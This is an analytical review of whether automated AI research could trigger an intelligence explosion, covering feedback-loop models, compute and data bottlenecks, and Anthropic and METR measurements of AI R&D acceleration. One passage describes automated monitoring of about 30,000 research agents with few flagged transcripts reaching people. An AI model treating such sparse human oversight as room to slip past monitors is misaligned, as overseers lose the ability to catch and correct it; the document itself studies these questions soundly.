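Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle term. If a company spends its money well and gives an input a tenth of its budget, 1% more of that input raises output by about 0.1%. AI's share of research spending therefore indicates how much extra AI labour would add. The paper combines this with an estimate that improving a model by one index point is equivalent to running roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. Multiplying that percentage by AI's share of spending gives the gain in research effort per point.

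Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, and most of the rest has gone to computing. Even if AI labour replaced every human researcher and took over exactly that third, each index point would raise research effort by 5% to 10%, which is still short of 15%.

AI labour would need at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold, even with the 30% figure. With the 15% figure, it would narrowly miss the threshold even with the whole budget. Better AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas, so a fixed supply of chips would limit what they can add.

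These results are uncertain because the 15% to 30% range comes from research published in 2023 and combines two studies that used different tasks and models. The calculation also ignores the possibility that better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would strengthen the loop.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. In the simplest version of its illustrative model, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce and therefore research effort. Progress then accelerates whenever the return to research is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that return at exactly 1, so on these assumptions small errors in the data could change whether the model predicts acceleration.

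### Revenue that pays for more chips

The calculations above hold the number of chips fixed, but better AI earns money that can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model. More capable AI raises output, output pays for computing power and data, and these make the next AI more capable. Output can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Part of the loop works without new algorithms, because more computing power alone improves models.

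The economic loop adds to the core loop, so neither has to reach the required total of 1 alone. With the 9% estimate, the core loop supplies 0.56. The economic loop would supply the other 0.44 if each index point raised the money available for computing by about 4%. That 4% figure comes from the paper's formula and again assumes that salaries take a third of research spending and computing takes the rest.

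For a single company, 4% doesn't look like much. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the index rose 16 points in under two years, so revenue grew by more than 4% per point. But some of that growth would have come without better models, as customers found uses for the ones they had. Most of the companies' spending is also paid for by investors rather than customers, and chip prices go up if every company buys more at once.

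The loop is much weaker so far across a whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. The economic loop is also slower than the research loop because someone has to build the data centres first, and in the United States local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This slower pace is one reason the authors leave the economic loop out of their main calibration.

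### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that about 1.8 times stronger would be enough. Naam uses their model, so the difference must come from the inputs, most likely the estimate of how much research effort better AI adds.

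In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam gives more weight to how much extra research gets done than to what engineers say about their own productivity. Naam reports that OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam also reports that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each.

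The table shows how much this choice matters. Only the gain in research effort over the 16 index points varies, and the other numbers are from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Gain in research effort | Basis | Gain per point | Loop must be stronger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Anthropic engineers' own estimate | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2-fold | top of a METR survey of technical workers | 4% | 3.6 times |
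| 1.6-fold | OpenAI's experiments per researcher | 3% | 5.2 times |
| 1.4-fold | bottom of the METR survey | 2% | 7.3 times |

The lower rows are rough because the surveys and OpenAI's figures cover different people and periods. Still, using a count of experiments instead of the engineers' estimate is enough to move the figure from 1.8 to the lower end of Naam's range.

Counting experiments probably understates the gain, though. A company short of chips can't run many more experiments however good its AI becomes, but AI could help its researchers choose experiments that teach them more. The 15-minute tasks show that AI research is far from fully automated, but they are weaker evidence against acceleration than they seem. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement in AI adds, and that can be large while people still do much of the work. Naam makes a stronger point in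 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could reliably complete grew much more slowly than influential forecasts implied.

### How much a larger AI workforce adds

Naam also disputes the gains that explosion models assume from adding researchers. In Forethought's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam argues that experiments with large teams of AI agents show far smaller gains on hard problems. In the clearest results, each tenfold increase in agents brings at best the same small improvement as the last, which is too little to sustain the loop of AI improving AI.

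Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that ten times as many agents achieve about as much as a single agent using three to five times as many tokens. By that measure, doubling the number of agents is equivalent to giving a single agent 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens. This is a smaller gain than either explosion model assumes but a much larger one than Naam expects. Ord had hoped for a lower figure because this one makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

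Dwarkesh Patel expects automated AI researchers to improve suddenly, as AI mathematicians did. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him as saying that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because computers can check many of the answers. In a week, an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work as a person.

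Fifty times as much research work would not make progress 50 times faster. If researchers' labour makes up a third of research costs and the number of chips stays the same, research effort rises about 3.7-fold (the cube root of 50). With a return to research of 1, progress would jump at first, then fall back to its old pace once algorithms were about 3.7 times better than they would otherwise have been. Progress would keep accelerating only if the better algorithms produced still better researchers fast enough, and Patel's 50-fold gain does not establish that they would.

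Evidence that AI progress has sped up faces a similar difficulty. *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also reports sceptics' reply that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster. An acceleration that depends on ever more chips can sustain itself only if AI brings in the money to pay for them. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

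The same post argues that the dispute may matter less than it seems, because AI will surpass people in most fields within fairly few years even at today's steady pace. If so, people could lose their usefulness without an intelligence explosion. But today's pace has depended on rapid growth in staff and computing power. If the loop is as weak as Naam believes, progress will slow whenever that growth does.

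## Computing power, data and judgement as limits on automated AI research

Automated AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas and data to train their models, and they may be unable to do some parts of research for years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that without these obstacles, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half once AI does all AI research. The review has 22 authors, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic.

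The calculation starts from the current rate of software improvement, which doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Estimates from three fields of AI research imply a return to research of about 1.4, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take 17 months, after which progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. For two of the three fields, however, the margin of error includes returns below 1, at which progress would slow down.

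The calculation also assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which Naam disputes. If doubling the labour only doubled the pace, and the return to research stayed at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is still very fast. The calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data, which could make a much bigger difference.

### Millions of researchers sharing the same chips

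AI researchers can rarely tell by thought alone whether a new training method works, so they train a model with it and compare the result with a model trained the old way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of models and the other 90% went to experiments.

Full automation would make research labour plentiful without adding chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. The automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people now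 use for experiments.

They might make up for the shortage by choosing their experiments better, or they might mostly wait their turn.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. If σ is below 1, this could happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

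The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The method is to see how companies respond to prices. If the price of computing halved relative to wages, companies with a σ of 2.58 would use about six times as much computing power per employee. With a σ of zero, they would use no more per employee than before, because extra computing is useless without extra people.

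The baseline model, which counts raw computing power, gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

The alternative model counts experiments run at close to the size of the largest current AI models. If a company has ten times the computing power but its models also take ten times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, the price of experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they could not use people instead. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

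| Data | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the left-hand column, a different way of calculating computing prices moves σ from well above 1, the critical threshold, to just below it. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but that is true only of the right-hand column.

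One argument for the alternative model is that adding the size of the largest training runs to the analysis completely changes the estimate, which should not happen if raw computing power is the right input. But Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. Research computing is therefore a fixed multiple of training computing in their data, so adding training runs would have had a large effect whichever model was right. The same assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although this is the input whose effect they wanted to measure.

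The third is doubtful. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training in the same year. The two figures may count different things. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Even with better data it would be hard to choose, because chips got cheaper, wages rose and models grew over the same few years. It would be better to run an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour. They also suggest a survey, cheaper still, that asks research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

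### How tight the limit would be

A value of σ below 1 puts a ceiling on how much AI labour can speed up research, but the ceiling may be high. Forethought's research note *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. If computing and labour start with equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), so it falls to 2 when σ is 0.5 and to 1, meaning no gain, when σ is zero.

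Scarce chips have a larger effect on whether progress keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues take their estimates of the return to research from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When Ho and Whitfill allow for computing by giving it two thirds of the weight in research, the return to extra labour falls to about a third of its former value, which is below 1. The tenfold speed-up in a year and a half then disappears, even though this version still treats chips and labour as fairly easy to substitute (σ is 1).

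Some software improvements also work well only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If training runs stopped growing, part of this progress might stop too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which is otherwise optimistic about acceleration, accepts that this could halve the return to research and "very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software alone.

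The way around this limit would be for AI to get better at predicting how large models will perform from experiments on small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Researchers already make such predictions for some purposes. A single improvement would allow more useful experiments but wouldn't remove the limit, so AI would have to keep making smaller experiments informative. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, which seems fair. Limited computing power is also the obstacle most likely to stop an acceleration in software progress.

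Training runs also take time, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much this would slow automated research. A fixed training time would still allow the faster-than-exponential growth that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes. For example, if a new model arrived every quarter and squared the previous model's score, a score of 2 would become 4, 16 and then 256 within nine months.

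### Learning without human examples

Language models have been trained mostly on text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work and build practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the results. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from.

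Forethought identifies two problems that would arise once AI systems did the research. The first is that experts can supply examples only up to their own level, so an AI that is already better than they are has to construct its own, which takes scarce computing power. The second is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind them, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. When an AI invents a replacement, there is no such material to learn from. A model that needs far more examples than a person does could therefore be mediocre at using its own inventions, even if it is an expert on earlier methods.

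Forethought argues that both problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they would lengthen each new step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months with enough data. If missing data makes each step 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still shorter than the one before.

The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If the first improvement had no handicap and the slowdown factor then grew by half at each step, the three improvements would take 12, 13.5 and about 15 months, so progress would slow down. A constant handicap is plausible for the paradigm tax, since every new method starts without a library. It is less obviously plausible for data quality, because creating a useful challenge for a system may get harder as the system improves. In Forethought's favour, checking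 an answer is often easier than finding it, and an AI can think for a long time to produce an example that later models learn to match quickly. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long, but nobody has measured the handicap, so that estimate is an informed guess.

Forethought accepts that a shortage of training data could also delay the point at which AI takes over the research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but far less data that shows good research judgement.

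*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, collects arguments that the availability of data will determine how fast automated AI research advances. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that research consists of many skills that take experience to learn, from designing experiments to coordinating dozens of projects, and that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for the leading AI developers, says that people who try to go too fast will "just produce slop". To train models against attacks that hide malicious instructions in ordinary text, the company needs experts in such attacks, but few are available to hire.

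McIntyre's experience is good evidence about the present, when people still build the environments, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI can build them. AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because an AI agent can change a training program and soon see whether the model improved, whereas in biology the feedback may come from a slow and noisy laboratory experiment. Missing data therefore looks more likely to delay the automation of AI research, or the spread of AI into other work, than to stop an acceleration that has already begun.

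### The tasks that only people can do

Many models of an intelligence explosion treat a better AI as equivalent to more researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this makes quality and quantity interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

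Tadepalli's own model splits AI research into tasks that complement one another. AI performs some of them and people do the rest. AI can improve by becoming more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already perform, or more capable, so that it can perform a larger share of the tasks.

The table is for a company with 100 human researchers, with σ between tasks set at 0.5. It shows how much faster research goes than with the people alone, if everyone works where they are most useful.

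| AI labour, in researcher-equivalents | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 9,000 | 4.0 times | 53 times |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labour adds almost nothing, because research still has to wait for the people doing the other half. When AI learns to do 90% of the tasks but gets no cheaper, research is limited to ten times its original speed, because the total workforce is only ten times as large. The gain is much larger when AI labour increases tenfold and AI can also do 90% of the tasks.

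An acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if the cost of running AI falls fast enough and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. Progress on one cannot make up for a shortfall on the other.

The second condition is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses the length of tasks instead. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and from 2023 this length doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combines this trend with the lengths of METR's tasks and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. Slightly less than half of the growth in task length came from better software, and only that part counts here because the model holds the number of chips fixed.

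Tadepalli then asks how much each doubling of research effort has produced of each kind of improvement. On the central estimates, a doubling made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and sustained acceleration requires slightly more than 2. A doubling also raised the limit that human-only tasks place on research by a factor of about 11, far more than necessary. So the tasks that only people can do have been disappearing quickly, and the cost of running AI looks like the tighter constraint.

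Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli points out that this is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations leave out experiments' need for computing power, which could prevent an acceleration in many of the cases where both conditions hold. They also leave out the possibility of AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an acceleration more likely.

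Task length is a questionable measure of what AI can do in research. An experienced scientist may need only a minute to pick the one worth running from ten proposed experiments, yet that choice may be the hardest part of the project. Under the model, such a short task would be among the first that AI could do. METR's tasks are also mostly software and research problems with a definite result, so they are weak evidence about judgement. The human-only share may therefore be shrinking more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

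If judgement remained the one thing AI could not supply, the limit on research speed would depend on how many people could supply it. Suppose 1% of research tasks need human judgement, AI does all the others at no cost, and σ is 0.5. If every researcher can move to the remaining tasks, research can go up to 10,000 times faster. If only the people who already do those tasks are good at them, it can go at most 100 times faster. Radford's example suggests that the lower figure is more realistic, since research judgement is rare even among researchers. In either case, a small group of people would stay necessary for a long time, but research could still speed up very greatly.

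### When one half of the work gets better and the other does not

AI will probably become good at improving some parts of model training before others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this unevenness can make progress accelerate for a while and then stall.

Suppose training a model requires two processes, and the computing costs of the two add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the processes, overall efficiency A follows from

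1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let the second process cost 90 units of computing power and the first 10, and suppose AI can improve only the second.

| Second process becomes | Its cost | Total cost | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| no better | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| 2.25 times as efficient | 40 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 times | 9 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| infinitely efficient | 0 | 10 | 10 |

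The last three rows show Amdahl's law again. With the feedback loop, acceleration also ends long before overall efficiency reaches its ceiling. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.9%, because that process accounts for 90% of the cost. By the third row, it accounts for less than half. Each further improvement then raises overall efficiency by less, and so does less to help AI find the next one.

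The condition for acceleration shows where the turn comes. Take a self-feedback of 0.4, and suppose that 1% more overall efficiency raises the pace of discovery in the second process by 1%. If s is that process's share of the cost, overall efficiency accelerates when

0.4 + s − (1 − s) > 1

The term (1 − s) appears because the second process's share of the cost shrinks as it improves. The left side starts at 1.2 and has fallen to 1 when s is 80% (the second row of the table). Acceleration therefore ends once overall efficiency has doubled, although a tenfold gain is possible in principle. After that, growth keeps slowing until AI can also improve the first process.

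A spurt can also end because the process being improved is close to its limit. If the low-level programs that run on the chips already use half of the chips' capacity, perfect programs would only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work like this, where testing a change takes little computing power, and less with designing new kinds of network, where a test may require a large training run. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, is an early example. Whitfill and Wu report that it cut the training time of language models by 1%.

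A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last. The evidence would be stronger if the gains came from several parts of model training, including parts that are expensive to test.

### Getting better only at what a computer can check

The same unevenness could appear in what AI can do outside the laboratory, because only abilities that help with AI research drive the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow abilities from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and their condition for accelerating algorithms does not include the broad ones.

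Broad abilities will accelerate too only if each further gain in algorithms keeps improving them by roughly the same amount. Suppose the research loop has a total strength of 1.1, enough to accelerate. If each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency also reduces the effect of further gains on broad abilities by 0.2%, the total strength for broad abilities is only 0.9. Algorithms would then improve ever faster while the growth of broad abilities slowed. Mathematics and software might advance much faster than work with slower or messier feedback.

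Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a company's automated researchers would raise its models' test scores without making the models much better at running a business or curing a disease. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Reed argues that AI, like people, gets good at what it practises, and that AI companies have no way to give it practice at most jobs. The internet contains the actual work of coding, but for most other jobs it contains only commentary on the work. Training a model on that commentary is like teaching a chess program with articles about chess instead of games. Building an AI that needs fewer examples does not solve the problem if there are no examples to learn from.

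Reed argues that simulated practice would not solve the problem either, because a simulation needs a measure of success and its designers may not know how to define one. Even in coding, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on one well-known benchmark. In business, much of the information that matters does not exist until customers respond to an actual product. Reed concludes that AI will acquire broad abilities only through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

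Forethought's main objection is that Reed's argument applies to trained models but not to the methods that train them. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games. Engineers developed the transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for survival on the savannah but can also learn string theory. Automated researchers would therefore only need to find an algorithm that learns new jobs as quickly as people do, rather than master every job inside a data centre.

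Reed doubts that they could recognise such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes developing it on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as unfamiliar accounting software or an online game, along with a few real jobs. This seems a good answer for computer work, but it is less convincing for physical or commercial work, which does not give the quick, exact feedback that success at many digital tasks may depend on.

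The new algorithm would still need data from each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience of that occupation in four months. That might well be enough for tasks that a worker finishes in a day. But the recordings would miss any consequences that took more than four months to appear, such as whether a manager's decision to build a factory looked like a good idea five years later.

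Companies may also refuse to share the recordings, because their methods protect them from competitors. Forethought expects many to agree if only they can use the AI trained on their data. It guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. Reed expects the owners of such data to have more bargaining power than they realise. That power may not last for the workers in the recordings, because the AI can learn from them only until it has learned the job.

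## What is measured inside AI companies

If scarce computing power or scarce judgement limits automated research, the companies that have automated the most should run into the limit first. Most of the published figures come from one of them, Anthropic, which chooses what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like these.

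### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 the company released Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It includes the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research tasks by how much of the work its model Claude does. The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from automation level 0 (AL0) to AL5. The table combines the definitions and figures in Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

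| Level | What AI does | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | nothing at AL0, rising to less than AL3 | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | large parts of a task, under close human direction | roughly two thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with nobody involved | none |

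In February Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat service. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If the AI ratings overstate Claude's role, the 26% figure is too high. The same bias would have raised February's figure too, so it is less likely to explain the rise than the level, provided the rating method stayed the same.

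thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The first date requires only that the current trend continue. The second requires work to reach AL5, where the share is still zero, so there is no trend to extend.

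People have also handed much of the supervision to software. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. People see about 50 of those. Software already does nearly all of this kind of checking at Anthropic, although *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that verification will be the scarce human contribution. The figures don't show how much the software misses.

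### Code review as the slow step

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company's code output grew. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

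Suppose engineers used to spend four days a week writing code and one day reviewing it. Reviewing eight times as much code at the same speed would take eight days a week. Even if Claude wrote everything instantly and the engineers did nothing but review, they could handle only five times as much code as before. To merge eight times as much, they would have to review each line faster or let a machine do part of the reviewing.

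Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Using AI for review fits Coey's argument that bottlenecks attract automation. But the reviewer would have missed about two thirds of those bugs, so it can't replace people yet.

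The essay mentions a second queue, made up of ideas, tools and simulations. Staff who work with AI now produce far more of these than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

Research output need not grow as much as code, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa, a researcher at METR, models what the increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). In all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. For example, if code takes up half of a researcher's time and can partly make up for other work (a σ of 1), eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If Claude needs twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions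 and conclusion.

### Choosing the next experiment

Claude is already better than people at some research with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the comparison with people is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

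In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Automated researchers that rely on small experiments to use fewer chips would face the same difficulty applying their results to larger models.

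Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It selected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

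These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, researchers would have to choose badly in more than two thirds of all decisions for its suggestions to beat theirs more often than not. So the test is good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but it does not show that Claude should make the decisions.

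In its essay, Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. It argues that research could still speed up a lot, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI did all of that, each researcher could direct far more work, though they would still need enough chips to carry it out.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR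 took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. One reason to give it some weight is that METR did not initially expect it. METR explains in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power.

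The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
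| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Alternative assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

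The starting point is also uncertain. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than Anthropic's was then, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.5. The 1.4 figure for all developers' models might reflect this, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. However, METR warns that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

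METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. This only partly answers the sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its progress, because companies also spend heavily on experiments and on running AI agents. The finding also does not show that the acceleration could sustain itself without more chips, since computing power kept growing throughout.

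METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In the main estimate, the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic's earlier public account was more cautious. Brinsa reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a higher overall figure plausible. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judges it plausible that Anthropic's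 July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic staff report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In October, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

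Both the 12 and the 1.9 could be right if part of the research process has not sped up. Suppose that staff do their own work 12 times faster, while everything else, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole process becomes 1.9 times faster if the staff's work used to take up 52% of the time:

1 / (0.48 + 0.52/12) = 1.9

Alternatively, faster staff may partly make up for scarce chips. If σ is 1, research effort is multiplied by 12 raised to the power of labour's share of research costs. A share of about 26% gives a multiplier of 1.9. The actual share is about a third, which would give 2.3, well within METR's range.

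Both versions fit the October figures, but they imply very different futures:

| Staff's own work speeds up by | Pace of research if the rest takes as long as before | Pace of research if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 times | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 24 times | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| without limit | 2.1 | no limit |

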